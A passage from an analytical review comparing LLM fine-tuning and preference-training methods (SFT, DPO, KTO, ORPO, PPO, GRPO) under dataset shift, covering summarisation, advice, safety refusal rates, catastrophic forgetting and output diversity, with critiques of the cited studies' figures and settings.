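A team that chose the model with the smallest gap between its Reddit and news win rates would have rejected this recipe. On OLMo, the mixed-SFT DPO model won 87.78% of comparisons on Reddit and 66.90% on news, a gap of 20.88 points. The DPO model trained only on Reddit data looked almost perfectly robust, with a gap of −0.96 points, but it won only 40.74% on Reddit and 41.70% on news. The mixed-SFT model's win rate was therefore about 25 points higher on the news articles the team cares about.

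### Cooking advice and violent requests

On the advice task, the choice of method made less difference on Llama. The base model won 61.37% of comparisons on cooking questions. After SFT and preference training on engineering questions, win rates ranged from 58.05% (PPO) to 62.00% (GRPO), so none of the five methods clearly improved on the base model. Pseudo-labels helped again, and SFT on the teacher's answers reached a win rate of 76.04%.

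PPO and GRPO often did better on cooking than on engineering, with gaps as low as −8.24 for PPO and −7.75 for GRPO, but the base model already had a gap of −6.78. Something about the cooking questions, or the human replies used for comparison, made wins easier there even before training. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that exploration helps a model adapt to a small change of subject, but policy-gradient training changed the gap very little from the base model's in those runs.

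OLMo's advice results favour stopping after SFT. After SFT on engineering advice, it scored 64.35% on cooking questions. Preference training on engineering pairs then lowered that score by about 6 points with DPO, KTO, PPO or GRPO, and by 16 with ORPO. SFT on the cooking replies gave 66.68% and SFT on the teacher's answers gave 66.74%, so a stronger teacher added almost nothing for this model on this task.

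Safety depended much more on the training data. The Llama base model scored 38.40% on cybercrime and 32.90% on violence, and the OLMo base model scored 35.94% and 48.22%. After SFT on cybercrime responses, the violence scores were 39% to 42%, so learning to handle cybercrime requests did little to improve how the models handled violence requests.

GRPO's results show how much a policy-gradient method depends on its reward model. With a reward model trained on the cybercrime pairs, Llama scored 43.90% on cybercrime and 39.50% on violence. With pseudo-labelled data for both SFT and the reward model, it scored 99.80% and 95.60%. The gap between datasets was nearly the same in both cases, at 4.4 and 4.2 points, even though the first model was unsafe most of the time and the second rarely was.

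Among the methods without pseudo-labels, KTO without SFT did best on OLMo, scoring 74.52% on cybercrime and 76.49% on violence. DPO without SFT scored 55.20% and 58.12%. KTO's good-or-bad labels may suit safety better than a ranking of two responses that could both be harmful. In this study, however, the labels came from pairs that ranked one response as safer than the other, so a response labeled "good" could still be harmful.

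DPO also undid some of what SFT had achieved. OLMo scored 99.78% and 95.64% after SFT on the teacher's safe responses, and DPO on the pseudo-labelled pairs reduced these scores to 74.52% and 63.14%. KTO and ORPO kept both scores above 95%. The drop under DPO resembles the fall in refusal rates that Razin and colleagues traced to likelihood displacement, although here the rejected responses came from the dataset and not from the model.

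### What the adaptation data contributed

Averaging the news table across its rows and columns gives a rough comparison of how much data and method affect the results. On Llama, the average over the five methods rises from 52.6% with only Reddit data to 77.1% with pseudo-labels, a range of about 25 points. The average over the four kinds of data runs from 58.0% for ORPO to 65.7% for GRPO, a range of about 8 points. On OLMo, the ranges are 25 points for data and 13 for method, with PPO lowest and DPO highest.

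Pseudo-labelling accounts for most of that difference. On Llama, without that column, the range for data falls to 7 points and the range for method rises to 11. On OLMo, the two ranges are 13 and 14 points. A team that has no teacher model, or doesn't want to use one, should therefore give the method about as much thought as the SFT data.

Preference training also failed to improve on pseudo-labelling with SFT alone on Llama. SFT on the teacher's news summaries gave a win rate of 83.4%, and all five methods then lowered it: KTO by 0.4 points, ORPO by 1.0, GRPO by 3.2, DPO by 4.9 and PPO by 22. On OLMo, DPO added 1.7 points and ORPO 0.9, while the other methods lowered the score. The gain from pseudo-labelling thus came almost entirely from imitating the teacher during SFT rather than from the synthetic preferences. On the advice task with Llama, the methods likewise at best matched SFT on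 the teacher's answers.

Replacing human-written Reddit summaries with the teacher's news summaries changes both the subject matter and the writer. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues also had the teacher summarise the Reddit posts and trained Llama on those summaries. Together with the earlier runs, this covers all four combinations of subject matter and writer for SFT. The table shows the win rates on news.

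| Text used in SFT | Human-written summaries (%) | Teacher's summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 36.07 | 44.15 |
| News articles | 54.90 | 83.37 |

The teacher's Reddit summaries raised the news score by only 8 points, while switching from teacher-summarised posts to teacher-summarised news raised it by another 39. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from using text from the target dataset.

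But the answer depends on which change we count first. If we start again from human-written Reddit summaries, switching to human-written news summaries adds 19 points, and then switching to the teacher's summaries adds 28, more than half of the total gain. Together the two changes add 47 points, far more than the 27 points from adding their separate gains, so neither can be credited with the larger share on its own. The teacher helps most when it writes about the articles the model will have to summarise.

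For DPO, the researchers could test only three of the four combinations, because nobody has collected human preferences for the news articles. Teacher-written Reddit data raised DPO's news score from 58.09% to 62.88%, and teacher-written news data raised it to 78.50%. Here too, results from the missing combination might have changed how much of the gain appears to come from the subject matter.

The amount of synthetic data mattered little. With a tenth of it, Llama's news score changed from 83.37% to 83.68% for SFT, from 83.01% to 84.38% for KTO, from 82.38% to 82.58% for ORPO and from 78.50% to 77.08% for DPO. This answers the objection that the news dataset may have done better in the main experiment because it is three times the size of the Reddit one. It also greatly reduces the pseudo-labelling needed, since a tenth of the dataset is about 29,000 articles. The test didn't include PPO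 or GRPO.

The order of the SFT stages made a large difference on Llama. The news score was 56.40% when SFT on news came before SFT on Reddit, and 35.22% when it came after. Karouzos and colleagues explain that early training on news teaches the model the style of news, while late training on news damages the summarising skill it learned from Reddit.

That explanation doesn't fit the single-stage runs. SFT on Reddit alone gave 36.07% on news, so adding a news stage afterwards lowered the score by less than a point. SFT on news alone gave 54.90%, and adding a Reddit stage raised it by 1.5 points. In both orders, the score stayed close to where the first stage had left it. Oddly, training on 287,000 news articles raised the base model's score by 39 points but didn't improve a model already trained on Reddit. A learning rate or adapter setting that weakened the second stage would also produce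 this pattern.

The second SFT stage did improve the DPO results. DPO after news SFT alone scored 67.83% on Reddit and 56.82% on news. With Reddit SFT in between, it scored 91.88% and 65.56%. The extra stage probably helped by making the policy's responses more like those in the preference pairs, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training improves when the stored responses resemble what the starting policy would generate. A team planning to use DPO on old labels should therefore fine-tune the model on text from the labelled dataset shortly before preference training, even if its users will submit a different kind of text.

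### The teacher, the references and the judge

The study's evaluation favours pseudo-labelling. Pseudo-labelling treats the summary that comes with each news article as the worse response, and the evaluation counts how often the model beats summaries of the same kind. In a check of 200 synthetic news pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's summary 96.5% of the time. The figure for cooking advice was 97.5%. The researchers present this as support for the synthetic labels, but GPT-5-nano was also the judge in the main experiment, so the check shows only that this judge prefers the teacher's responses.

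The score to expect from SFT also depends on which summaries the model is trained on. A model that learned to write exactly like the dataset's summaries would win about half of its comparisons with them, so Llama's 54.9% after SFT on those summaries is about what successful training should produce. Training on the teacher's summaries would give a win rate of about 96.5% if the model learned to match them exactly. Part of the gap between target SFT and pseudo-labelling therefore exists because GPT-5-nano rates the teacher's summaries above the dataset's.

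It is uncertain whether readers would agree with the judge. The summaries in the news dataset are terse notes, while the teacher's instructions asked for comprehensive ones. For a travel article about the Greek island of Kefalonia, the dataset's summary has 50 words, the Reddit-trained DPO model's has 35, and the pseudo-labelled DPO model's has 100. The judge's instructions did ask for concise summaries, but a judge biased towards detail would still favour pseudo-labelling. The pseudo-labelled models also tend to reuse the teacher's stock phrases, a drawback that can't be seen by comparing one summary at a time.

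Karouzos and colleagues compared the judge's choices with people's only on the advice task. For each subject, volunteers compared 60 pairs of responses, and three people judged each pair. The table leaves out ties. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Subject | Agreement between judge and each person (%) | Kappa with the judge | Average agreement between people (%) |
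|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 61.7 to 78.0 | 0.23 to 0.55 | 69.3 |
| Cooking | 61.8 to 80.0 | 0.22 to 0.48 | 77.2 |

The judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. This is a modest standard, because people disagreed on nearly a third of the engineering pairs and the volunteers weren't required to have expertise in either subject. With 60 pairs, each agreement rate is also uncertain by roughly 6 percentage points. For summaries, which supply the study's most striking results, the researchers rely on earlier comparisons between people and GPT-4, a different judge.

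They also suspected that the judge failed to notice when an answer was in the wrong style. One cook asked why people put celery, carrots and onions under a roasting turkey. A DPO model trained on engineering advice wrote mostly about fat running off the pan, smoke and fire, where a cook might have talked about stock and gravy. The standard judge tends to accept such an answer as helpful because it is clear and gives reasons.

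The researchers therefore rescored the cooking answers with instructions to reward a professional culinary style and penalise engineering jargon. The table shows by how many points each Llama model's win rate changed.

| Training data | SFT only | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | −3.02 | −3.83 |
| Mixed SFT | −0.44 | +2.14 |
| Target SFT | −3.49 | −2.77 |
| Pseudo-labelled | +1.56 | +3.48 |

They read the fall in the top row as evidence that the small gaps on the advice task partly reflect an insensitive judge. But models that had SFT on real cooking replies fell by about as much, even though their training data showed them how people in that forum write. Perhaps the new instructions reward polished, professional prose more than they penalise engineering habits. The teacher writes that way and forum users mostly don't. The check also left out PPO and GRPO, so it doesn't show which family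 of methods carries more of the source dataset's style into the new one.

### Single runs and unequal settings

Karouzos and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of their learning rates. The first lists $10^{-6}$ for DPO, KTO and ORPO. The second lists $10^{-5}$ for DPO, $8 \times 10^{-7}$ for KTO and $10^{-6}$ for PPO and GRPO. If the second account is right, DPO's rate was more than twelve times KTO's, although KTO usually needs the higher rate. DPO's rate was also ten times that of the policy-gradient methods, which would let it move much further from its starting point in the same number of steps. That alone could produce a very high score on Reddit and a large gap. If the first account is right, KTO was still at a disadvantage.

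The penalties also differed. $\beta$ was 0.1 for DPO and KTO, while PPO's KL coefficient was 0.01, which restrains the policy less for the same difference in reward.

In theory, changing the SFT data should shift the optimum of PPO and DPO in the same way. In these runs, replacing Reddit SFT with mixed SFT raised DPO's news score by 10 points on Llama and 25 on OLMo, while PPO's moved by less than 2 points on either model. Different penalties or incomplete training could explain this discrepancy, so it doesn't refute the theory. But it does suggest that the study's results reflect the five particular set-ups more than the five objectives.

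The study does not report variation across seeds, and some of its results look as if they came from runs that barely trained. On Llama, DPO raised the Reddit win rate by 30 points after Reddit SFT but by less than 2 after news SFT. On OLMo, it lowered the win rate by 2 points after Reddit SFT and raised it by 51 after news SFT. All four runs used the same Reddit pairs, and nothing in DPO's loss predicts such a reversal between two models of similar size.

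In seven of the fifteen Llama summarisation runs that started from SFT and used no pseudo-labels, preference training changed the Reddit and news scores by at most 3 points each. After news SFT, the three direct methods also did not change Llama's measured diversity. A higher learning rate or a second pass through the data might have changed the ranking in those settings.

PPO's safety results on OLMo are a stronger reason for the same doubt. The base model's gap was −12.28 points, and all four PPO models had gaps between −11.86 and −12.94. Two of them scored 36.60% and 36.75% on cybercrime, and 49.54% and 48.61% on violence, all within 1.4 points of the base model's scores. SFT on the teacher's responses had brought OLMo above 95% on both kinds of request, so a PPO run that started from the SFT model would have had to lose nearly all of that gain to finish so close to the base model. A fault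 in loading or training the model is a simpler explanation, so these four runs shouldn't count as evidence that PPO can't transfer safe behaviour.

An early version of the paper also gives conflicting Reddit win rates for PPO with pseudo-labels on Llama, 31.87% in the text and 71.87% in the table. The lower figure implies a gap of −29.55, and the early version cited it in warning that policy-gradient training on pseudo-labels can fail badly across datasets. The higher figure implies an ordinary gap of 10.45. A later version keeps the table's figure and drops the warning. Both versions give PPO a win rate of 61.42% on news, much lower than that of the SFT model it started from.

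Finally, the study tests transfer in only one direction for each task. Training on cooking advice and testing on engineering would have helped to separate a method's ability to transfer from the relative difficulty of the two datasets. The cooking dataset already contains the preferred replies needed for this experiment. For summarisation, the reverse experiment would first require people to compare summaries of news articles.

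## Other tests on datasets and tasks not seen in training

Kirk and colleagues ran the first systematic test of PPO on unfamiliar data, three years before the five-method study. One of their experiments also trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles, so we can use it to check the five-method study's odd finding that PPO improved results on news but worsened them on Reddit.

### PPO on news articles and harder instructions

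Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with their summaries. They trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and then ran PPO with $\beta = 0.05$. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes sixteen summaries and the reward model picks one. This uses the reward model without changing the policy, which helps separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of PPO training. GPT-4 compared each summary with the human-written one.

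Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on both Reddit and news, followed by PPO and then SFT. All three did worse on the unfamiliar news articles by similar amounts, so PPO kept its lead over SFT but did not have a noticeably smaller generalisation gap. PPO's lead over SFT on Reddit strengthens the suspicion that something went wrong in the PPO runs of the five-method study.

The reward model ranked 75.8% of Reddit comparisons correctly and 71.6% of human comparisons of news summaries. The news comparisons came from OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, so this dataset has some human preferences, although Karouzos and colleagues treated it as unlabelled. People agree less often about news summaries, which limits the accuracy any reward model can reach, so this one may judge them almost as well as it judges Reddit summaries. The win rates also suggest this. If the reward model had become worse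 at choosing summaries, best-of-16's win rate should have fallen further than SFT's, but it didn't.

This is direct evidence that a reward model trained on preferences between Reddit summaries can also predict preferences between news summaries. But the test only measured accuracy on stored pairs, and a policy trained against the reward model may still produce summaries that the reward model scores too highly.

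For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used the AlpacaFarm project's released models, which are also based on LLaMA 7B. They tested these models on new instructions generated in the same way as the training data, on the more varied AlpacaEval set, and on Sequential Instructions, whose prompts contain several steps that often build on each other. PPO beat best-of-16 and SFT on all three. The generalisation gaps were about equal on AlpacaEval, but PPO's was much smaller on Sequential Instructions.

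In direct comparisons, PPO's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions, a difference that did not appear in the gaps. Kirk and colleagues suggest that PPO's advantage over SFT grows as the data become less familiar. That is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from one difficult dataset, and their experiments included no direct preference method.

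### Direct preference methods on the same instructions

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, extended this design to DPO, KTO and ORPO. They trained AlpacaFarm's SFT model with each method on 9,686 instruction examples and 10,796 safety examples. Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each response was at least as good as a reference response, one quality at a time. The qualities included factuality, which covers completeness as well as accuracy, and proactivity, which means that a refusal also warns of the consequences or offers a harmless alternative.

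The table gives the percentage of responses, sampled at temperature 1, that matched or beat the reference. None of the three datasets was used for training. BeaverTails consists of harmful requests.

| Method | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, Sequential Instructions | Conciseness, AlpacaEval | Proactivity, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.5 | 75.8 | 48.7 | 9.9 |
| PPO | 58.9 | 75.4 | 56.1 | 46.1 |
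| DPO | 66.2 | 85.0 | 25.6 | 63.2 |
| KTO | 66.9 | 85.8 | 31.9 | 36.8 |
| ORPO | 62.1 | 81.1 | 44.1 | 22.7 |

DPO and KTO had the highest factuality scores on unfamiliar instructions, while PPO did no better than SFT. Length may explain part of DPO and KTO's lead, since they also had the lowest conciseness scores and a longer answer is more likely to be complete.

The paper's PPO results are inconsistent. On Sequential Instructions at temperature 0.1, one table gives PPO 74.5% for factuality and 58.7% for conciseness, but the error rates in another table imply 84.2% and 18.0%. If the second pair is correct, PPO is about as factual as KTO and less concise than any other method, which would undermine the paper's conclusion that PPO best balances conciseness with proactivity.

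To check the judge, three people rated 1,920 responses in total. Their verdicts matched the judge's 98.4% of the time for harmful answers, 84.8% for proactivity, 77.6% for factuality and 63.2% for conciseness. Each verdict had only two options, so random verdicts would match people's half the time, and the conciseness scores are therefore not very reliable. The rated responses came from four larger models, including the judge itself, so agreement might be different for the weaker models in the experiment.

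The methods differed most in safety. The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered at temperature 1 when it should have refused. DataAdvisor is another set of harmful requests not seen in training. Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2, but without PPO.

| Method | BeaverTails, LLaMA | DataAdvisor, LLaMA | BeaverTails, Qwen2 | DataAdvisor, Qwen2 |
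|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.1 | 91.3 | – | 83.4 |
| PPO | 17.9 | 2.0 | – | – |
| DPO | 11.0 | 2.4 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.3 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| ORPO | 41.6 | 45.8 | 47.6 | 59.8 |

The table leaves out SFT's BeaverTails result on Qwen2 because the published figure, 0.4%, seems to have changed places with a false-refusal rate.

On LLaMA, PPO and DPO scored about the same on DataAdvisor, where their 0.4-point difference over 1,000 prompts is smaller than its standard error. DPO was safer on BeaverTails, leading by 6.9 points, which is more than three standard errors. DPO refused at most 2.2% of harmless requests and PPO at most 5.2%, so neither method achieved its safety by refusing everything. The three direct methods differed from each other far more than DPO differed from PPO.

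SFT's 91.3% isn't a fair measure of SFT as a method, because the SFT model wasn't trained on safety data. The familiar safety test was probably also easier than the unfamiliar ones. Janiak and colleagues built it only from prompts for which both stored responses were safe, and even the SFT model wrongly answered just 19.5% of them. The increase on DataAdvisor therefore reflects harder requests as well as poor transfer.

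### Why KTO trails DPO here

In the five-method study, KTO without SFT was much safer than DPO on OLMo, handling 76% of violent requests safely compared with DPO's 58%. Here, on LLaMA, KTO handled about 66% of DataAdvisor requests safely compared with DPO's 98%, and wrongly answered 14 times as many as DPO did. Most of this reversal comes from DPO's higher score, although the figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies measured safety differently.

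The way Janiak and colleagues selected their safety pairs is a likely reason for this. Every pair contained one safe and one unsafe response, and Xu and colleagues had made DPO much safer by filtering their pairs in the same way. In the five-method study, the preferred response only had to be the safer of the two. Clean labels should also help KTO, because every response labeled "good" is then safe, so they can't explain why KTO fell behind.

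KTO's settings could explain this result. Janiak and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ for KTO and 0.1 for DPO, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for both. With a larger $\beta$, KTO's gradient fades after a smaller change in the log-ratio, and KTO usually needs a higher learning rate than DPO. The high $\beta$ and low learning rate would both keep the KTO model close to its starting point, an SFT model that answered nine in ten of the DataAdvisor requests. In the five-method study, KTO and DPO had the same $\beta$, and the best KTO model had no SFT stage.

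But the base model matters too. On Qwen2, KTO wrongly answered 15.8% of DataAdvisor requests and DPO 42.1%, with the same judge and prompts. If the Qwen2 runs used the published settings, those settings can't fully explain the LLaMA result.

The training mixture and the safety measure probably affected the absolute rates more than the ranking. The safety data here covered many kinds of harm, so the new requests differed less in subject from the training data than in the five-method study. However, about half of the mixture was ordinary instructions, for which training rewards answering rather than refusing. The moderation service in the five-method study might also pass a politely worded answer that helps with a crime, whereas the judge here was instructed to look for such answers. Nobody has tested whether these differences affect KTO more than DPO.

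### Causal questions with the cues removed

Policy-gradient methods had a much clearer lead in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026), where every question has an exact answer. One question describes a world with no confounding factors, where the probability of an outcome is 0.4358 without a certain cause and 0.0511 with it. The correct answer is the difference, 0.3847.

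The researchers started with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. After a short SFT stage, they trained it on 3,500 questions with each method. SFT, DPO and KTO used solutions written by a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. PPO and GRPO used the model's own attempts, with rewards for a correct final answer and the right format. The table shows accuracy in per cent on CaLM, an existing benchmark with the same kinds of question, and on three altered versions.

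| Method | CaLM | Confounded questions only | Irrelevant facts added | Necessary facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.0 | 39.2 | 50.1 | 51.9 |
| SFT | 70.2 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 54.4 |
| DPO | 52.4 | 39.0 | 48.3 | 55.3 |
| KTO | 57.4 | 38.2 | 51.3 | 56.6 |
| PPO | 92.1 | 80.8 | 88.9 | 78.2 |
| GRPO | 93.5 | 86.5 | 92.0 | 86.5 |

When necessary facts were missing, the correct response was to say so.

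Two further tests checked whether high scores carried over to altered questions. Rewording the questions lowered every method's score by about the same amount, between 6 and 8 points. Removing the instruction that named the quantity to calculate affected the methods very differently. The average for PPO and GRPO fell only from 92.8% to 89.6%, while SFT fell from 70.2% to 39.5%. DPO and KTO fell from an average of 54.9% to 30.9%, slightly below the starting model's 33.9%. SFT may have taught the model to match the name of a quantity to a formula, which fails once the name is gone.

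The models trained with DPO and KTO barely learned the original task, so they scored low on the altered questions mostly because they hadn't learned the task, rather than because they couldn't transfer what they had learned. The experiment also didn't test DPO trained on the model's own checked answers. Lanchantin and colleagues found that this version nearly matched GRPO in mathematics, so PPO and GRPO may have scored higher here because of fresh responses and exact feedback rather than the policy-gradient loss.

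GRPO also beat DPO and SFT on CaLM with other base models: Mistral 7B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. But with Mistral, SFT beat GRPO 42.1% to 36.3% when the questions contained irrelevant facts.

Training on causal questions hardly changed scores on unrelated mathematics tests. The starting model averaged 72.7% on three such tests, and the trained models scored between 71.5% (DPO) and 74.2% (SFT). In Li's OXRL benchmark, methods also differed little on tasks other than the one used for training.

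### What training on a new task erases

Training often damages a model's existing abilities more than that, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared forgetting under SFT and GRPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, coding and instruction following. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO preserved much more of the model's earlier ability. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

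Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct policies, and online training finds one close to the starting model. They illustrate this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd by naming a digit, where any even digit counts as correct for an even image. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.1 and the odd digits 0.4 in total. Sampling answers and reinforcing the correct ones leads to 0.83 for "4" and 0.17 for "8", a KL divergence from the original of $\log(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$. SFT with "8" as the only label also produces a policy that is always right, but its divergence is much larger, at $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$.

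Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards and under certain conditions on the policy class, policy-gradient training converges to the correct policy with the smallest divergence. Divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods and settings in the digit experiment, and 71% for language models. These figures are for forward KL. The theorem concerns reverse KL, which explained 93% of the variation in the digit experiment.

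Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on fresh responses and makes bad responses less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two features separately on the science questions. A method that sampled fresh answers and imitated the correct ones caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which makes stored wrong answers less likely, caused about as much as SFT. The fresh responses, rather than the negative examples, seem to protect old abilities. The test didn't include DPO or KTO, which might stay closer to the starting model than SimPO because their losses contain a reference policy.

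SFT doesn't necessarily forget more than reinforcement learning. In the digit experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise divergence preserved more than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. Forgetting therefore depends on the policy that training produces, and training on fresh samples is one way to keep that policy close to the original.

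In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same ranking of GRPO and SFT with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. SFT on responses from the starting model wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, but generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. This is good evidence that fresh responses matter more than the penalty or the way GRPO calculates advantages.

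*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) challenges parts of this account. It reports that on one dataset, divergence on the training data had a moderate positive correlation with forgetting, but on another, its correlation with forgetting of instruction following was often negative. Each correlation came from only six results, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

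Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object more strongly in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained models that handle both images and text on a sequence of recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning still caused severe forgetting, and GRPO's KL penalty made new tasks harder to learn without preserving performance on old ones. They argue that earlier studies used benchmarks that were too old or too narrow, so the models may have known the material from pretraining. Their result contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning is immune to forgetting, but not the finding that it causes less forgetting than SFT on a single new task.

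The penalty fails, they argue, because it measures divergence on prompts from the new task, while forgetting happens on the old one. They prove that the change in average reward on the old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum response length in tokens, and $\bar D$ the average KL divergence per token on the old task's prompts, along responses written by the old policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, 40-token summaries and a divergence of 0.001 per token, the loss can't exceed about 0.14.

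Luo, Wang and colleagues assume that the old data are no longer available. The team in the running example still has its news articles, so it could add a KL penalty for those articles, similar to HyPO's but computed on summaries written by the SFT model.

How much this team would gain is uncertain. In the five-method study, training on Reddit pairs with DPO, KTO or ORPO after SFT on news didn't lower either model's news score. Summarising posts and summarising articles may be too similar for training on one to erase skill at the other. The forgetting experiments by Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues rewarded correct answers, so their results may not hold for a learned reward.

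### Changes inside the model

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in internal activations between models trained with different methods. They used PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO to train Llama, Qwen and SmolLM models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on versions of the UltraFeedback preference dataset.

At each layer they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations which of two responses is preferred. They also trained crosscoders, which break down the activations of the original and trained models into a common set of features. A crosscoder can show whether a feature has kept its direction in the activation space, turned towards a new one, or weakened.

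| Method | How easily a probe can identify the preferred response | Main change in features |
|---|---|---|
| KTO, GRPO | More easily | Existing features kept and new ones added |
| PPO, SimPO | About the same | Little change |
| DPO | Less easily on Llama and Qwen | Shared features rotated |
| ORPO | Less easily on Llama and Qwen | Shared features weakened |

These groups don't match the division between policy-gradient and direct preference methods. Sinha and colleagues suggest that DPO and ORPO do worse because they use differences in log-probability as a one-off classification signal, while PPO, GRPO and SimPO improve the policy iteratively. This explanation can't be right for SimPO, which trains on stored pairs as DPO does.

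The internal changes also don't track response quality. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored by a language model, the original Llama model scored 6.33. DPO raised the score to 6.45 even though it made preferences harder to read from the activations, while KTO made them easier to read but left the score almost unchanged at 6.31. Probes can detect information in a layer even if the model doesn't use it when writing.

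ORPO is the exception, because the Llama model trained with it also wrote badly, scoring just 2.12 on MT-Bench. Under ORPO, Qwen's score fell from 7.35 to 5.41, but SmolLM's fell only from 4.84 to 4.70, and the tracked SmolLM feature stayed about as active as before. The weakened features may therefore result from two failed runs rather than a general effect of ORPO, which is sensitive to its learning rate.

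Sinha and colleagues didn't test the models on a new preference dataset or alter any features to see how the responses changed. A more relevant experiment would be to fit a probe to Reddit preferences and check whether it still picks the better of two news summaries after each kind of training. If the probe succeeded, and disabling the features it relies on made the models' news summaries worse, that would show that the models use a preference learned on Reddit when they summarize news.

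## Measurements of output diversity

Kirk and colleagues found that PPO had higher win rates but less varied outputs. The PPO model's summaries of the same text differed much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. OPT models of five sizes showed the same pattern. There was no meaningful difference in measured logical diversity.

PPO's summaries of different texts were also more alike than SFT's, though by a much smaller margin. Kirk and colleagues consider this the first rigorous evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback causes mode collapse across prompts. They argue that the reward model can't be the only cause, because best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model left across-prompt diversity about the same or higher. However, this is a mild test, because best-of-16 sampling can make a summary at most sixteen times as likely as before, while PPO can shift much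 further towards summaries that the reward model scores highly.

### Five methods on the same news articles

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on news for every method they used to train Llama. In each cell below, the first number is semantic diversity and the second is EAD, the n-gram score.

| Method | Source only | Mixed SFT | Target SFT | Pseudo-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.46 / 0.86 | 0.31 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.77 | 0.07 / 0.51 |
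| DPO | 0.24 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.72 | 0.30 / 0.77 | 0.07 / 0.52 |
| KTO | 0.41 / 0.76 | 0.31 / 0.77 | 0.30 / 0.77 | 0.07 / 0.51 |
| ORPO | 0.32 / 0.76 | 0.31 / 0.77 | 0.30 / 0.77 | 0.08 / 0.53 |
| PPO | 0.21 / 0.63 | 0.25 / 0.76 | 0.31 / 0.77 | 0.22 / 0.62 |
| GRPO | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.30 / 0.76 | 0.31 / 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.62 |

With pseudo-labels, PPO and GRPO have about three times the semantic diversity of the other methods, which supports the researchers' conclusion that online reinforcement learning preserves diversity. Training with only Reddit data does not support it. In that setting, PPO has the lowest semantic diversity of all the methods, and GRPO ranks above DPO but below KTO. PPO and GRPO also have the two lowest n-gram scores.

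"Preserves" is also an odd word for the pseudo-labelled results. SFT on the teacher's summaries had already reduced semantic diversity to 0.07, and the direct methods left it there. If PPO and GRPO started from that SFT model, they increased its diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that exploration and the KL penalty kept these policies from converging on the teacher's templates. But the SFT model had already converged on those templates, so a KL penalty that holds the policy close to it would not be expected to restore diversity. Nor would the reward model, which was trained to score the teacher's summaries higher.

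PPO's diversity may have less favourable explanations. Its win rate on news was 22 points below the SFT model's, and worse summaries can be more varied. PPO's pseudo-labelled results also closely resemble its results with only Reddit data: 0.22 and 0.21 for semantic diversity, 0.62 and 0.63 for EAD, and win rates of 61.4% and 59.7%. The pseudo-labelled run may therefore never have picked up the teacher's style. The GRPO result is harder to dismiss because GRPO kept a win rate of 80.2%, only 3.2 points below the SFT model's. If other runs reproduced it, it would be the study's best evidence in favour of a policy-gradient method.

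In the source-only column, PPO, GRPO and DPO were effectively tied in quality on news, so quality can't explain their differences in diversity. GRPO also did well here, with a semantic diversity of 0.35, compared with 0.24 for DPO and 0.21 for PPO. DPO had the most varied wording of the three, so GRPO led only in diversity of meaning.

A higher diversity score doesn't always mean better summaries. The most varied model in the table, trained with SFT on Reddit alone, won only 36% of comparisons on news, and much of its variety may have come from summaries that went wrong in different ways. A more useful reference is 0.30, the score from SFT on the news dataset's own summaries, because that training teaches a model to vary its writing about as much as the people who wrote them. By this standard, DPO and PPO trained on Reddit data were too uniform on news, while GRPO and ORPO were close to 0.30.

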